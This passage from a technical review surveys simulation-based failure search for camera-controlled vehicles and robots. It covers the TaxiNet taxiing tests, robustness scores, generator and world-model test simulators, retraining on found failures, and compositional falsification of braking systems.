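They also tried a selection of the patterns on a real rover. Of those that had caused a failure in simulation, 95% also caused one on the rover. However, the simulation had predicted only 67% of the rover's failures, so a pattern that seems harmless in simulation may still be dangerous. The taxiing studies have no comparable test, although Julian and colleagues suggest using a real aircraft to check X-Plane's accuracy.

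### Disturbed images in other robots

Research on robot arms has found the same gradual build-up of errors as in the taxiing runs. *BadWAM* (2026) tests robot policies that predict future camera images as well as actions. Small pixel changes reduced one policy's success rate from nearly 100% to between 40% and 43% across 20 repeated trials. The first altered action often looked harmless. Failed runs accumulated much larger changes in their actions than successful ones, which suggests that most failures came from steady drift rather than one bad action.

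Most of these attacks need access to the network's weights, as Marabou does. *SEBA* (2025) doesn't need them to attack reinforcement learning policies that receive images. It searches directly for image changes that reduce the policy's expected reward, rather than training an attacker to choose pixel values by trial and error, which becomes impractical with so many pixels. On five simulated control tasks, it reduced the reward more than any method it was compared with, including some that work well on short lists of sensor readings but lose much of their effect on images.

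## Varying weather, light and position in a simulator

Testers can also alter a camera image indirectly, by changing the scene that the simulator renders. They choose a time of day, a type of cloud and a starting point on the runway, and these choices and the controller's steering determine every image in the run. Light and shadows change as they would outdoors, and testers have far fewer values to search, perhaps six per run instead of 128 per image.

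### Turning a requirement into a number

Temporal logic is a notation for stating what must be true and when. The symbol □ means "at every moment from now on", and ◇[0,10] means "at some moment in the next ten seconds". Boeing's requirement for TaxiNet, that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the centreline, is written □(|p| ≤ 1.5).

A run either meets this requirement or breaks it, but a search also needs to know how close it came. The robustness ρ of a run gives the smallest margin at any moment:

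ρ = min over t of (1.5 − |p(t)|)

Suppose the aircraft is 0.3, 0.9, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.5 m from the centreline at five successive moments. The margins are 1.2, 0.6, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0 m, so ρ = 0.3 and the run meets the requirement. If the third distance were 2.1 m, its margin would be −0.6 m, and ρ = −0.6 would mark a failure. (This number describes a whole run and has nothing to do with a network's local robustness around one image.)

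An aircraft that starts 8 m off the centreline breaks this requirement immediately. For such starts, Fremont and colleagues used ◇[0,10]□(|p| ≤ 1.5), which gives the aircraft ten seconds to come within 1.5 m and then requires it to stay there. "Always" takes the worst moment and "eventually" takes the best one:

ρ = max over t ≤ 10 of [min over t′ ≥ t of (1.5 − |p(t′)|)]

As t increases, the inner minimum covers fewer moments, so it can only rise or stay the same, and t = 10 always gives the highest value. The score is therefore 1.5 m minus the largest distance from the tenth second onwards. An aircraft that starts 8 m off and stays within 1.2 m after ten seconds scores −6.5 on the first requirement and 0.3 on the second.

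Robustness, ρ, depends only on the worst moment, so an aircraft that strays 0.1 m too far for an instant gets the same score as one that does so for twenty seconds. It also doesn't account for how likely a failure is, so minimising ρ is a search for any failure (falsification) rather than for likely ones.

### Finding TaxiNet's failures

Fremont and colleagues tested TaxiNet with VerifAI, a toolkit that Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019) presented in *VERIFAI*. The toolkit simulates scenes, calculates ρ for each run, and can use the results to choose the next scene. Testers describe the scenes in Scenic, a programming language whose programs define probability distributions over scenes. For the TaxiNet study, the team connected VerifAI to X-Plane and extended Scenic so that a search algorithm could set some values while the program drew the others at random.

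Boeing supplied the network without revealing which images it had been trained on, so the testers at Berkeley could not target known gaps in the training data. They later learned the training settings, trained their own version and repeated the experiments. The published figures come from the repeated experiments.

The main scenario varied four things:

- **Time:** anywhere between 6 am and 6 pm, with equal probability.
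- **Weather:** with probability 2/3, no rain and any of six cloud types. Otherwise, between 25% and 100% rain, with a cloud type that can produce it.
- **Position:** up to 8 m either side of the centreline and up to 2,000 m along the runway.
- **Heading:** up to 30° away from the runway's direction.

Each run lasted 30 seconds. This was enough time to reach the centreline from every starting position in the ranges, so a good controller could have avoided every failure.

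In more than 4,000 runs with randomly drawn scenes, TaxiNet broke the weaker requirement 44.8% of the time, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1% of runs. Failures were so common that random sampling was enough to find them. The scenario probably includes many more awkward starts than normal taxiing does.

VerifAI stores the settings and ρ of every run in a table. By plotting ρ against one setting at a time, Fremont and colleagues found three problems:

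- In the early morning, TaxiNet consistently failed to follow the centreline, apparently because the light was dim. In the late morning, almost every run succeeded.
- Between about 1,350 and 1,500 m along the runway, the aircraft veered off completely, with ρ near −30. Another runway crosses there and interrupts both the centreline and the edge markings.
- Clouds made performance worse at 8 am but better at 2 pm.

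The third result was puzzling, because images are bright on a clear afternoon, and TaxiNet did very well at noon, the brightest time. In the images, the team noticed that the aircraft's shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and then moves across it. Clouds make this shadow much fainter.

To test whether the shadow was the cause, they ran a new scenario with no clouds and varied only the time of day. They chose the times with a Halton sequence, which covers a range more evenly than random draws. With shadows on, performance fluctuated strongly through the afternoon. When they switched off shadow rendering in X-Plane, the fluctuations disappeared.

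Finally, they repeated the failing runs with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates. Every run then met the requirement, so the failures came from errors in perception.

### Reading causes from a table

Unlike an altered pixel, each column in the TaxiNet table has a meaning by itself, and a tester can change one setting while holding the others fixed. Even in the pixel-by-pixel test of the small taxiing network, the aircraft's position relative to the centreline dashes, a scene parameter, explained the results.

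People still need to look at the images as well as the table. The table had no column for the shadow, which appeared only as an odd interaction between time and cloud. With six settings, people could spot this in a few charts, but with dozens they could easily miss it.

The table also needs to include successful runs. In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) searched for road scenes in which a network failed to detect cars correctly, and recorded only the failures. Of 500 failures, 13 combined a forest road with a white car seen from behind and other cars facing the camera. They concluded that the network does not detect white cars driving away on forest roads. But the 13 failures are weak evidence for this unless we also know how often the network handled the same combination correctly.

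The table was still useful for finding more failures. Restricting the search to the settings it highlighted produced 329 failures in 10,000 attempts, compared with 103 for random sampling. A Halton sequence, which didn't use the table, produced 287.

### Effects that the simulator does not draw

The shadow experiment also shows that testers can miss failures when their simulator lacks detail. If X-Plane could not draw shadows, every test would have looked like the second half of the experiment, and TaxiNet would have seemed reliable on clear afternoons.

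In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) call it false confidence when a system passes a test in simulation that it would fail in reality. The opposite error is a false alarm, where an artefact of the simulator causes a failure that would not happen in reality. Of the 235 studies they reviewed on the gap between simulation and reality, only 61 reported more than one kind of measurement, such as image similarity together with driving behaviour. Even those did not necessarily show which differences change a test's result.

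A setting may also have no effect over part of its range. X-Plane seemed to draw rain only when the rain value was about 25% or more, so the TaxiNet scenario starts there. Runs at lower values would have been dry and would have made light rain look harmless in the table.

How much detail a simulator needs depends on what is being tested. Participants in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies that test automated driving, said a simulator can be adequate for testing planning and control but unsuitable for testing perception. A diffusion model can add missing conditions by repainting the simulator's images, as in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2024).

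The most direct way to check simulated results is to repeat the tests in the real world. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, did this with a self-driving car turning right while a pedestrian hesitates in the road. The centre of the car came within 2.5 m of the pedestrian in 2% of the 1,294 versions they simulated. They then ran seven versions on a test track, with a dummy as the pedestrian. On the track, the car was unsafe in five of eight runs of the versions that had failed in simulation, including one collision. It was safe in 14 of 15 runs of the others.

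The one exception shows that a good simulated score can mislead. The car kept 5.85 m away in simulation but came within 1.94 m on the track. This version had the second-highest ρ of the seven, but the team had labelled it marginal because its settings were close to those of failing versions. A tester choosing what to try on a track should therefore consider the results of neighbouring tests as well as ρ. The car detected obstacles with lidar, which measures distances with laser light, so these results provide little evidence of how well simulated camera images match real ones.

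### Reusing earlier simulations

Detailed simulations are slow, so Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2026) use fewer and shorter tests in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*. They divide a scene into parameters, which affect the whole run, and elements, which the controller can observe only from nearby. On a racetrack, the shape of the track is a parameter and each obstacle is an element.

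Suppose a car has completed a run, and the search then moves an obstacle near the end of the track. The car receives the same observations and takes the same actions until it is close enough to observe the change, so the simulator can resume from just before the first difference. To find that point, the method follows the old path through the new scene and compares the new observations with the recorded ones.

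The search adapts the rapidly exploring random tree (RRT), a standard algorithm for planning a robot's movements. Each node in the tree contains a scene, the car's path through it and everything the car observed. The search creates a new node by moving some of the obstacles in an existing one. In the best-performing versions, 80% of steps extend the node whose run came closest to a collision. The other 20% draw a random layout of obstacles and extend the node most similar to it, so that the search does not keep exploring around one near miss. To measure similarity, the full version compares both paths and layouts, which requires simulating each random layout, while the simplified version compares only layouts.

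Elimelech and colleagues tested the method on one system, a simulated car with lidar and a neural controller trained by reinforcement learning. The task was to place three round obstacles on a winding track so that the car crashed. The table shows the average number of simulated control steps before the first failure, over 20 attempts per method and track.

| Method | Short track | Medium track | Long track | Tests on the long track |
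|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scenes | 3,009 | 11,564 | 21,726 | 240 |
| Genetic algorithm | 3,457 | 12,586 | 19,357 | 211 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 2,199 | 7,901 | 14,411 | 156 |
| Random tree, no knowledge of the task | 3,731 | 7,192 | 14,547 | 195 |
| Simplified RRT | 1,766 | 4,703 | 7,518 | 110 |
| Full RRT | 2,397 | 4,524 | 8,250 | 120 |

On the long track, the simplified RRT needed 65% fewer steps than random scenes and 48% fewer than Bayesian optimisation, which builds a model of how the score depends on the scene. Most of the saving over random scenes came from choosing better tests, which cut the number of tests by 54%. The average test also became about 25% shorter, from 91 steps to 68.

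With random scenes, the number of tests before a failure has a standard deviation about equal to its mean, so an average over only 20 attempts is quite uncertain, with a standard error of roughly 22%. On the long track, the gain over random scenes is clear, but the gain over Bayesian optimisation is less certain. On the short track, the two methods needed almost the same number of tests (57 and 59).

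The method would save less simulation time in the TaxiNet study. Time of day and cloud change the first image, so the simulator would have to restart for every new value. A skid mark or a puddle far down the runway would suit the method better. Even then, finding where the images first differ could require re-rendering the camera images along the old path, unless the tester can calculate what the camera sees. Rendering may be the slowest part of a realistic simulator, and a count of control steps doesn't include the time this comparison takes.

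### Retraining on the failures

After finding failures, testers can add similar scenes to the training data. This may remove a whole class of failures, or the network may learn little beyond the added examples. The TaxiNet study provides unusually good evidence on this question because it compares data aimed at the failures with ordinary data from the same simulator.

Fremont and colleagues first replaced the training images with the same number of new ones from the main test scenario, once using random sampling and once using a Halton sequence. For a third network, they drew 50% of the starting positions from the stretch between 1,200 and 1,600 m, which includes the intersection, and 35% from the first 400 m, where the network also had difficulty. In the original scenario, 20% came from each stretch.

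In a separate experiment, they continued training the first of these new networks with 20% more images. The added images were either ordinary ones, ones from the intersection, or ones from a distribution that a cross-entropy search had shifted towards failures. After about 1,200 runs, that search had placed 79% of the starts between 1,400 and 1,600 m, so it had found the intersection without help.

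| Training data | Requirement met | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
| New images, random sampling | 82% | 3.9% |
| New images, Halton sequence | 83% | 0.6% |
| New images, more from the intersection and runway start | 86% | 0.5% |
| Random set plus 20% ordinary images | 85% | not reported |
| Random set plus 20% from the failure search | 82% | not reported |
| Random set plus 20% from the intersection | 73% | not reported |

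Most of the improvement came from ordinary images that covered the test conditions better. They eliminated the failures that depended on time of day and cloud, and the network then performed consistently through the day with each type of cloud. They did not solve the problem at the intersection. The third network, trained with more images from there, rarely left the runway but still typically strayed several metres from the centreline. It also did worse than the other new networks on the rest of the runway. The intersection may be so difficult because the markings are missing from the picture, which more training images cannot change.

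Adding only intersection images reduced the success rate from 82% to 73%, perhaps because the network lost accuracy elsewhere. A tester who checked only the intersection could have missed the drop. The smaller differences in the table are less reliable, since each row describes a single trained network and retraining might give a slightly different result.

The car-detection study by Dreossi and colleagues seems more favourable to training on failures. They added 750 misread images to a training set of 1,500 and tested the network on other images that the original network had misread. Precision, the share of reported cars that were real, rose by 14 to 16 percentage points, so the benefit extended beyond the added images. It rose by only 5 points when they instead cropped, flipped or blurred half of the existing images. However, they did not try adding 750 ordinary new images, and ordinary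 new images worked best when Fremont and colleagues expanded TaxiNet's training set.

Dreossi and colleagues repeated the search and retraining three times and still found new failures, though these became harder to find. Collecting enough of them took about 6 hours in the first round, 14 in the second and 26 in the third, and they stopped the fourth after more than 50 hours. The failures did not become milder, as precision on the newly found images fell from 70% in the first round to 59% in the second and 53% in the third. The study tested the network on single images, not in a car driving with it.

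Rasul and Yoon (2026), in *Bayesian Data Augmentation for DNN Retraining with Binomial Outcomes*, retrain a neural network that a drone uses to find a landing pad, and judge the result by closed-loop landings. They vary how strongly the training images are rescaled and brightened or darkened, retrain the network for each setting, and count successful landings in ten simulated attempts. They then use a statistical model to choose the next setting to try. The estimated success rate at the best setting was 87% at noon (95% interval 75% to 95%) and 82% at night (70% to 91%). The best brightness setting was 0.80 for noon and 0.60 for night, on a scale from 0 to 1. They tuned the network separately for each condition and report no test of the noon version at night, so retraining that works in one light may not work in the other.

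## Searching for failures among images made by a generative model

Testers can also replace the simulated camera with an image generator, a neural network trained to produce images like the camera's. Its inputs are the physical state s, such as the aircraft's position and heading, and a few numbers z, called latent variables, which change the image while the state stays fixed. With two latent variables, testers search over two numbers per taxiing image instead of 128 pixel values. If the generator is good, every image it produces still looks like a runway, which is rarely true of images made by changing pixels arbitrarily.

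### The loop with a generator in place of the camera

The generator G returns an image, the controller C turns the image into a control action, and the dynamics f carry the system to its next state:

s′ = f(s, C(G(s, z)))

The disturbance is now the latent z, so tree search or Q-learning can choose it directly. The generator turns that choice into pixels, a step for which Julian and colleagues needed a network verifier. If the latents are independent across time steps, the log-likelihood of a sequence is again a sum over the steps, now of log p(zₜ).

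Suppose an aircraft is 4 m from the centreline and heading 2° away from it. The searcher compares two latent vectors that produce different images of this state. The table shows the results of each choice, calculated with the taxiing equations and steering law of Katz and colleagues in one-second steps. The network's estimates are invented.

| | z = (0.1, −0.3) | z = (0.7, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated position and heading | 3.8 m, 2.5° | 2.5 m, −1.0° |
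| Steering angle | −3.9° | −1.4° |
| True position after 1 s | 4.17 m | 4.17 m |
| True heading after 1 s | −1.9° | 0.6° |
| True position after 2 s | 4.01 m | 4.23 m |

Both aircraft are in the same position after one second because that position depends on the old heading. But by then the aircraft on the left has turned back towards the centreline, while the one on the right is still drifting away. A search for failures picks the right-hand image and repeats the comparison from the new state.

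The likelihood term depends on the distribution of the latents. With standard Gaussian latents, the penalty is half the squared length of z, which is 0.05 for the left-hand image and 0.43 for the right-hand one. Katz and colleagues drew their latents uniformly between −1 and 1, so every image has the same density and all sequences of the same length are equally likely. With this generator, AST would rank failures only by how quickly they happen, and would otherwise be the same as falsification.

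### How Katz and colleagues built the taxiing generator

Katz and colleagues collected 10,000 X-Plane images from a 200 m stretch of the runway. They spread the aircraft's position evenly from −11 to 11 m and its heading from −30° to 30°, so the data include aircraft that have crossed the runway edge. They then reduced each image to the 8 by 16 greyscale pixels that the small taxiing network takes as input.

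The state doesn't include the distance travelled along the runway, which determines whether a painted dash or a gap appears in the camera image. The two latent variables are meant to capture such differences.

Katz and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks with opposite goals. The discriminator D receives an image and a state and estimates the probability that the image is real. The generator learns to raise this estimate for its own images, by minimising the average of

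log(1 − D(G(s, z), s))

The first generator was a convolutional network, which most network verifiers can't handle, so Katz and colleagues trained a smaller network to replace it, with four hidden layers of 256 ReLUs. They tried two training methods. In the first, the small network learned to copy the convolutional network's images, with a small bonus for images that the discriminator rated as real. In the second, it learned only from the discriminator.

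The version without copying suffered from mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a few of the kinds of image in its training data. It seemed to draw only views between the centreline's dashes. This could have badly distorted a stress test, because in the 2020 test the aircraft left the runway when it crossed the centreline in a gap. Drawing only gaps would exaggerate this danger, while drawing only dashes would hide it.

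The copying version generated both kinds of view, but often with strange artefacts when a latent was near −1 or 1. Katz and colleagues therefore limited both latents to between −0.8 and 0.8, which excludes 36% of the original square. A failure search over the full square would probably have ended up in the excluded part, because evenly distributed latents add no extra penalty at the edges, and images unlike anything in the controller's training data are good candidates for misleading it.

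As a check, Katz and colleagues simulated the taxiing loop from nine starting positions with real and with generated images. The paths were similar, and the aircraft stayed on the runway and approached the centreline in every run.

### Measuring which images are missing

Katz and colleagues also measured how well the generator covers the real images. For each training image oᵢ, taken in state sᵢ, they computed the distance to the closest image that the generator can draw for that state:

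dᵢ = min over z of ‖G(sᵢ, z) − oᵢ‖₂

The recall at distance r is the share of training images with dᵢ ≤ r. A network verifier solves the minimisation, so a large dᵢ means that the generator cannot produce the image, not that a random search missed the right latents.

The copying version had clearly smaller distances than the collapsed one. Its worst match was for a state near the limit of the training range and had an edge line at a slightly wrong angle. The collapsed version's worst match was missing large parts of a centreline dash. Cutting the latent range to 0.8 hardly changed the copying version's recall.

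Changing one pixel from black to white produces a distance of 1. Spread evenly over the image, the same distance is a change of 0.088 per pixel. In the 2020 stress test, changes of at most 0.028 per pixel, or a total distance of at most 0.32, were enough to drive the aircraft off the runway. A generated image can therefore be close to a real one by this measure and still lead to a different steering command. However, the verifier searched for the most harmful changes, whereas a generator's errors are not selected for harm.

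Recall penalizes a generator only for images it fails to produce. A generator that could draw any picture would therefore have perfect recall, even though most of its images would look nothing like a runway. Recall also can't detect scenes that are missing from the training data.

### How a generator can mislead the search

As with any simulator, the search cannot find failures in scenes that the generator does not produce. A generator trained on a plain stretch of runway cannot produce an intersection like the one where TaxiNet failed worst, and Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day for future work. Simulated images also differ from real ones, and *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) criticises this kind of work for not accounting for the difference.

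Artefacts in the generated images cause false alarms. A tester can check whether a failure is real by replaying the run in the original simulator, but the simulator has no setting that corresponds to z, so the replayed images may differ. For taxiing, the tester could start the aircraft from the same state at many points along the runway and see whether any of the runs fails. If none does, the failure may still be real, because it may occur only with a view that those runs did not include.

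The same distance in latent space can also change the picture by different amounts. In *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers*, Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed (2022) looked for latent directions that make a classifier misread handwritten digits. They started from an average digit and shifted one latent at a time until the classifier's confidence in the right answer fell to 50%. The shift needed varied between latents, so they gave each latent its own scale. Some latents added noise, while others bent the strokes, made them fainter or hid part of the digit.

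A Gaussian disturbance model would penalise a unit shift equally in all these cases, so the "most likely" failure would depend partly on how the generator's latent space is arranged. Le Coz and colleagues also found that image quality drops for samples far from the centre of the latent space, and they excluded the most distant ones. They tested single images, without a control loop.

If the searcher picks new latents for every image, the scene can flicker in ways that no camera would record. In an emergency braking system that receives 20 images per second, a latent that represents the sun's height could move the sun from the horizon to directly overhead in 0.05 seconds. In a failure search, this flicker produces false alarms. It makes a safety proof harder but doesn't invalidate it, because a car that stops under every possible flicker also stops in steady light.

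Redrawing the latent at every step can also make a real danger look negligible. Suppose that a tenth of the latent range misleads the controller, and that a crash requires the controller to be misled for ten steps in a row. If the latent stays the same throughout a run, as it would if it represented the weather, the run crashes with probability 0.1. If the test redraws the latent at every step, the probability that the controller is misled for ten given steps in a row is one in ten billion.

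Testers can avoid both problems by fixing some latents for the whole run and letting others change only gradually. In the taxiing task, the latents mainly represent the distance along the runway, which the aircraft's speed determines. A search that can set them freely could keep the aircraft in a gap between dashes for an entire run, even though the aircraft moves forward 5 m every second.

### Latents with a physical meaning

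Akinwande and colleagues replace the GAN with a small network whose latents can be physical quantities. They call it a stochastic world model. A world model is a network that learns to generate what a system would observe. In the colour version of Cai, Fan and Bak's emergency braking benchmark, where a car must stop before hitting a stationary obstacle, the latent is the sun's altitude, from 0° to 90°.

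The training data came from the driving simulator CARLA. The car drove 240 runs, each with a fixed sun altitude, and each of the 13,056 images was recorded with the state and the altitude. The network then learned to reproduce each image from those two inputs, without a discriminator. Training took about 30 seconds on one graphics processor.

The state passes through several layers that build up the picture, and the latents act only near the end, by changing each channel h of the picture:

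h → (1 + γ(z)) h + β(z)

γ and β are linear functions of the latents plus a constant. They rescale and shift a whole channel at once, so the state controls the layout of the scene and the latents control its appearance. This works for overall brightness and colour, but it probably can't make a shadow move across the picture, as TaxiNet's did in the afternoon. The sun's altitude alone also doesn't distinguish a low sun ahead of the car from one behind it.

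It is much easier to assign a realistic probability to a physical latent than to a GAN's latent. A tester can use the location, dates and hours of use to work out how often the sun is below 10°. The grey version of the braking benchmark uses a GAN whose four latents range from −0.01 to 0.01, and nothing indicates what range of lighting or weather these limits represent.

Akinwande and colleagues compared their models with the existing generators on images they kept out of their own training data. Structural similarity compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches, and is 1 for identical images. Pixel error is the root mean square error on a scale from 0 to 1.

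| Task | Generator | Parameters | Pixel error | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Convolutional GAN | 2.76 million | 0.0414 | 0.855 |
| | Small network copied from a GAN | 232,000 | 0.0407 | 0.849 |
| | World model | 50,000 | 0.0368 | 0.867 |
| | World model | 136,000 | 0.0330 | 0.898 |
| | World model | 231,000 | 0.0320 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grey | GAN | 430,000 | 0.1862 | 0.449 |
| | World model | 30,000 | 0.1667 | 0.713 |
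| Braking, colour | GAN | 3.86 million | 0.1908 | 0.489 |
| | World model | 29,000 | 0.1181 | 0.823 |

In the colour braking test, the world model scored much higher than a GAN with about 130 times as many parameters. But the world model received the true sun altitude for each image, while the GAN's latents stayed at the centre of their range. The grey world model did not receive the sun altitude and still scored 0.713 against 0.449, so the extra information probably explains only part of the difference.

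The comparison also favours the world models because their training directly rewarded low pixel error and high structural similarity, while a GAN learns mainly to produce images that its discriminator classifies as real. The GANs may also have trained on images showing different conditions, but Cai, Fan and Bak did not publish those images. In the taxiing test, however, the small copied network had an advantage because the GAN it copied had trained on the test images.

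All these scores compare each real image with a single generated one. A failure search also needs the generator to cover the variation in images at each state, and Katz and colleagues' recall metric would test that better. Even the best taxiing model has a typical pixel error of 0.032, slightly more than the 0.028 that was enough to cause a failure when a verifier chose the pixel changes. A tester has to compare the controller's outputs on real and generated images to find out whether such errors matter.

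### Closed-loop searches so far

Katz and colleagues suggest using their method to find failing runs but do not try it. Akinwande and colleagues search for failures as the first stage of a verification procedure. They divide the starting states of the braking task into 10,000 cells, sample 5,000 combinations of starting state and latents in each, and simulate the full loop. Random sampling was enough to find most of the failing runs, and about a third of the cells contained a failing run. They accept any failure, regardless of how likely its latents are.

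Outside the papers on verification, no published search seems to vary a trained generator's latents while a camera controller reacts to each new image. No one seems to have used adaptive stress testing (AST) to find the most likely sequence of latents that leads to failure, either. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) still lists systematic stress testing in controllable world models as future work.

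An early related paper, *Synthesis-guided Adversarial Scenario Generation for Gray-box Feedback Control Systems with Sensing Imperfections* (2021), replaces the true camera image with one taken from a slightly different state, such as one with the camera a little further to the left. The search then covers a few errors in the state instead of thousands of pixels. Each image is realistic on its own, but the method can't test a change in lighting that leaves the state the same.

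*EMPERROR* (2024) uses a generative model to imitate the output of a driving system's perception, such as the positions of detected vehicles, instead of generating images. It then searches for perception errors that lead a planner to cause a collision. This shows which perception errors are dangerous, but not which scenes would cause them.

The closest recent work, *StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026), uses video world models, which predict the coming camera images from the latest ones and a planned sequence of actions. These are diffusion models, so the initial random noise determines which future the video shows. If a robot drops an open bag from high above a table, for example, the contents spill in some videos and stay in the bag in others.

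StressDream searches for noise that produces a video of a failure described in words, such as "a collision occurs". The score is the difference between the log-probabilities that a vision-language model assigns to "yes" and "no" when asked whether the video matches the description. The search follows the gradient of this score, using an approximation that avoids backpropagating through every diffusion step.

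The noise can consist of about a million numbers, and at that size likelihood is a misleading guide to which noise is typical. The probability density is highest where all the numbers are zero, but a random draw almost never comes near that point. A vector of a million standard Gaussian values nearly always has a length close to 1,000, and half its squared length, the penalty that AST would apply, is about 500,000. Shrinking the vector by 1% would reduce this penalty by about 10,000, so an AST search would strongly favour shorter vectors, whatever their effect on the video. Seo and colleagues instead keep the length near its typical value and penalise regular patterns in the noise.

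In tests on driving and robot manipulation, the method raised recall for outcomes such as task failures from 54% to 94%. Recall is the share of dangerous action sequences that the method identifies, so it doesn't measure false alarms. Using the results to choose safer actions raised a robot policy's success rate from 39% to 71%.

The action sequence stays fixed while the search changes the video, so the policy doesn't respond to what the new images show. This works for comparing plans, but it can't reveal failures that build up as a controller reacts to a series of misleading images.

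### Learned world models as test simulators

In the taxiing and braking loops, the generator only produces the image, and known equations calculate the next state. A video world model has to learn the motion as well. If it predicts that a robot has grasped a cup when the gripper would have missed, every later image follows from that error.

In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested how faithfully seven such models reproduce the failures of robot policies. They ran each policy in a closed loop in the world model, then in a reference environment from the same starting state. In RoboTwin, a simulator for two-armed robots, they tested five policies on 20 tasks, with 50 reference runs for each combination. They also repeated the reference runs to measure how much the results vary by chance.

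Across policies, the best model's success rates correlated at 0.60 with the reference, compared with 0.94 for the repeated runs. For the stage of the task at which policies failed, no model's correlation exceeded 0.10, while the repeated runs reached 0.90. Each correlation was calculated from only five policies per task, although averaging over the tasks makes the results more reliable. On a block-sorting task, one policy failed in 66% of reference runs while grasping the small block and in 16% while placing it. In one of the world models, the figures were 6% and 46%, so an engineer who relied on that model would have tried to fix placing instead of grasping.

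The most serious problem for stress testing was that the models understated the effect of changes to the scene. Zhang and colleagues chose 60 pairs of similar scenes in which a policy's success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points. In 95.2% of comparisons, the world model showed a smaller difference than the reference. In one pair, turning a bottle by another 20° reduced a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Two models showed a drop of 20 points, one showed no change, and four showed an improvement. In the five models that showed no drop, a search for lower success rates would not have favored turning the bottle.

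*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that watches a two-armed robot and raises an alarm when its world model becomes unusually uncertain about the next images. Akinwande and colleagues cite it as showing that failures found in world models transfer to real systems, but Ward and colleagues did not search the model for failures and then try to reproduce them on the robot.

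The monitor learned only from successful runs of a robot handling cables in a data centre. On average, it correctly classified 92.0% of 16 test runs, including 95.1% of the nine failures and 87.9% of the seven successes. With so few runs, one more error would lower the overall figure by about six percentage points. A technician controlled the robot remotely, so the failures were not those of a learned controller.

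The monitor works because a model trained on successful runs becomes uncertain when something goes wrong. Using such a model to search for a controller's failures deliberately leads the model into those situations, where its predictions are probably least reliable. Training data for a test simulator should therefore include failures, as the taxiing data does with images from beyond the runway edge.

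In *Where World Models Break*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) search for errors in the world model itself. They vary the starting situation or the first few actions, within what the environment allows, and compare the world model's predictions with what happens in the environment. Their tool, BasinLens, fits a statistical model to the errors found so far and also changes one setting at a time in the worst cases.

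In PushT, a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into place, searches of 12,016 starting situations used 64 tests each. BasinLens found an error above a fixed threshold in 54.7% of searches, Bayesian optimisation in 40.6%, and random search in 10.9%. BasinLens's lead over Bayesian optimisation could be due to chance (p = 0.061). In another task, TwoRooms, changing only the starting position increased the average error in the predicted position from 13.2 to 89.0 pixels.

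The extreme results picked out by a search can come from random noise rather than a real weakness, so Shi and colleagues repeated their tests with new random seeds. For 24 selected situations, the error was about 11% higher than for the default start. In a separate experiment, situations next to the worst ones had an average error of 1.25, compared with 0.61 around middling ones and 0.55 around random ones. The errors therefore occur in whole regions, so changing a setting slightly won't necessarily avoid them.

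A search for controller failures can end up in regions where the world model predicts wrongly, because a wrong prediction can look like a crash. Testers could map these regions first and treat any failure found there as doubtful until they reproduce it in the reference environment. This would remove some false alarms, but it would not find failures that the world model never generates.

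## Separating perception errors from failures of the whole system

A perception error does harm only if the controller acts on it at a moment that matters. Suppose a car drives at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, and a network uses ten camera images per second to estimate the distance to it. When the estimate falls to 30 m or less, the car brakes at 8 m/s² until it stops, which takes 25 m.

If the network misjudges the distance by 40 m when the obstacle is 80 m away, the car's behaviour doesn't change, because 40 m and 120 m are both above the braking threshold. Smaller errors near the threshold can cause a crash. If the network reports 36, 34 and 32 m when the true distances are 30, 28 and 26 m, the car starts braking at 24 m, one metre too late, and hits the obstacle at 4 m/s. If the network misreads only the image at 30 m, the car brakes at 28 m and stops 3 m short of the obstacle.

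A test that measures only the size of perception errors can rank a harmless error as the worst. Running every possible image through a full driving simulation would avoid this mistake but would take far too long. Testers can save most of that work by first finding where an error could cause the whole system to fail.

### Always right and always wrong

Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, do this for systems that use a classifier, here a network that reports only whether an image contains an obstacle. Their method works as follows:

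1. Replace the classifier with one that is always right. Simulate the system from many starting conditions and map which ones are safe.
2. Do the same with a classifier that is always wrong.
3. Keep the starting conditions that are safe with the perfect classifier and unsafe with the useless one. This is the region of uncertainty.
4. Search the images that belong to this region for ones that the real classifier misreads.
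5. Run the full system, with the real classifier, on those images. If no run fails, update the region and repeat the search.

The first three steps need no images, so they involve only a few variables, such as speed and distance. The fourth step needs the classifier but no driving simulation.

Suppose the car in the earlier example has a camera that can see an obstacle 60 m away and a radar that detects it within 30 m. With a perfect classifier, the car brakes at 60 m and can stop from up to 31 m/s. With a classifier that always misses the obstacle, it brakes at 30 m and can stop from up to 22 m/s. If the car starts 60 m from the obstacle, the search for misread images only needs to cover speeds between 22 and 31 m/s, because the radar prevents a crash at lower speeds and even perfect perception can't prevent one at higher speeds.

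### The braking model and its results

Dreossi and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that approaches a stationary vehicle, starting at up to 40 mph and up to 60 m away. Radar measures distances within 30 m. Beyond that, the car relies on the classifier, which puts the braking system into a warning mode when it detects a vehicle. A run fails if the distance to the vehicle reaches zero.

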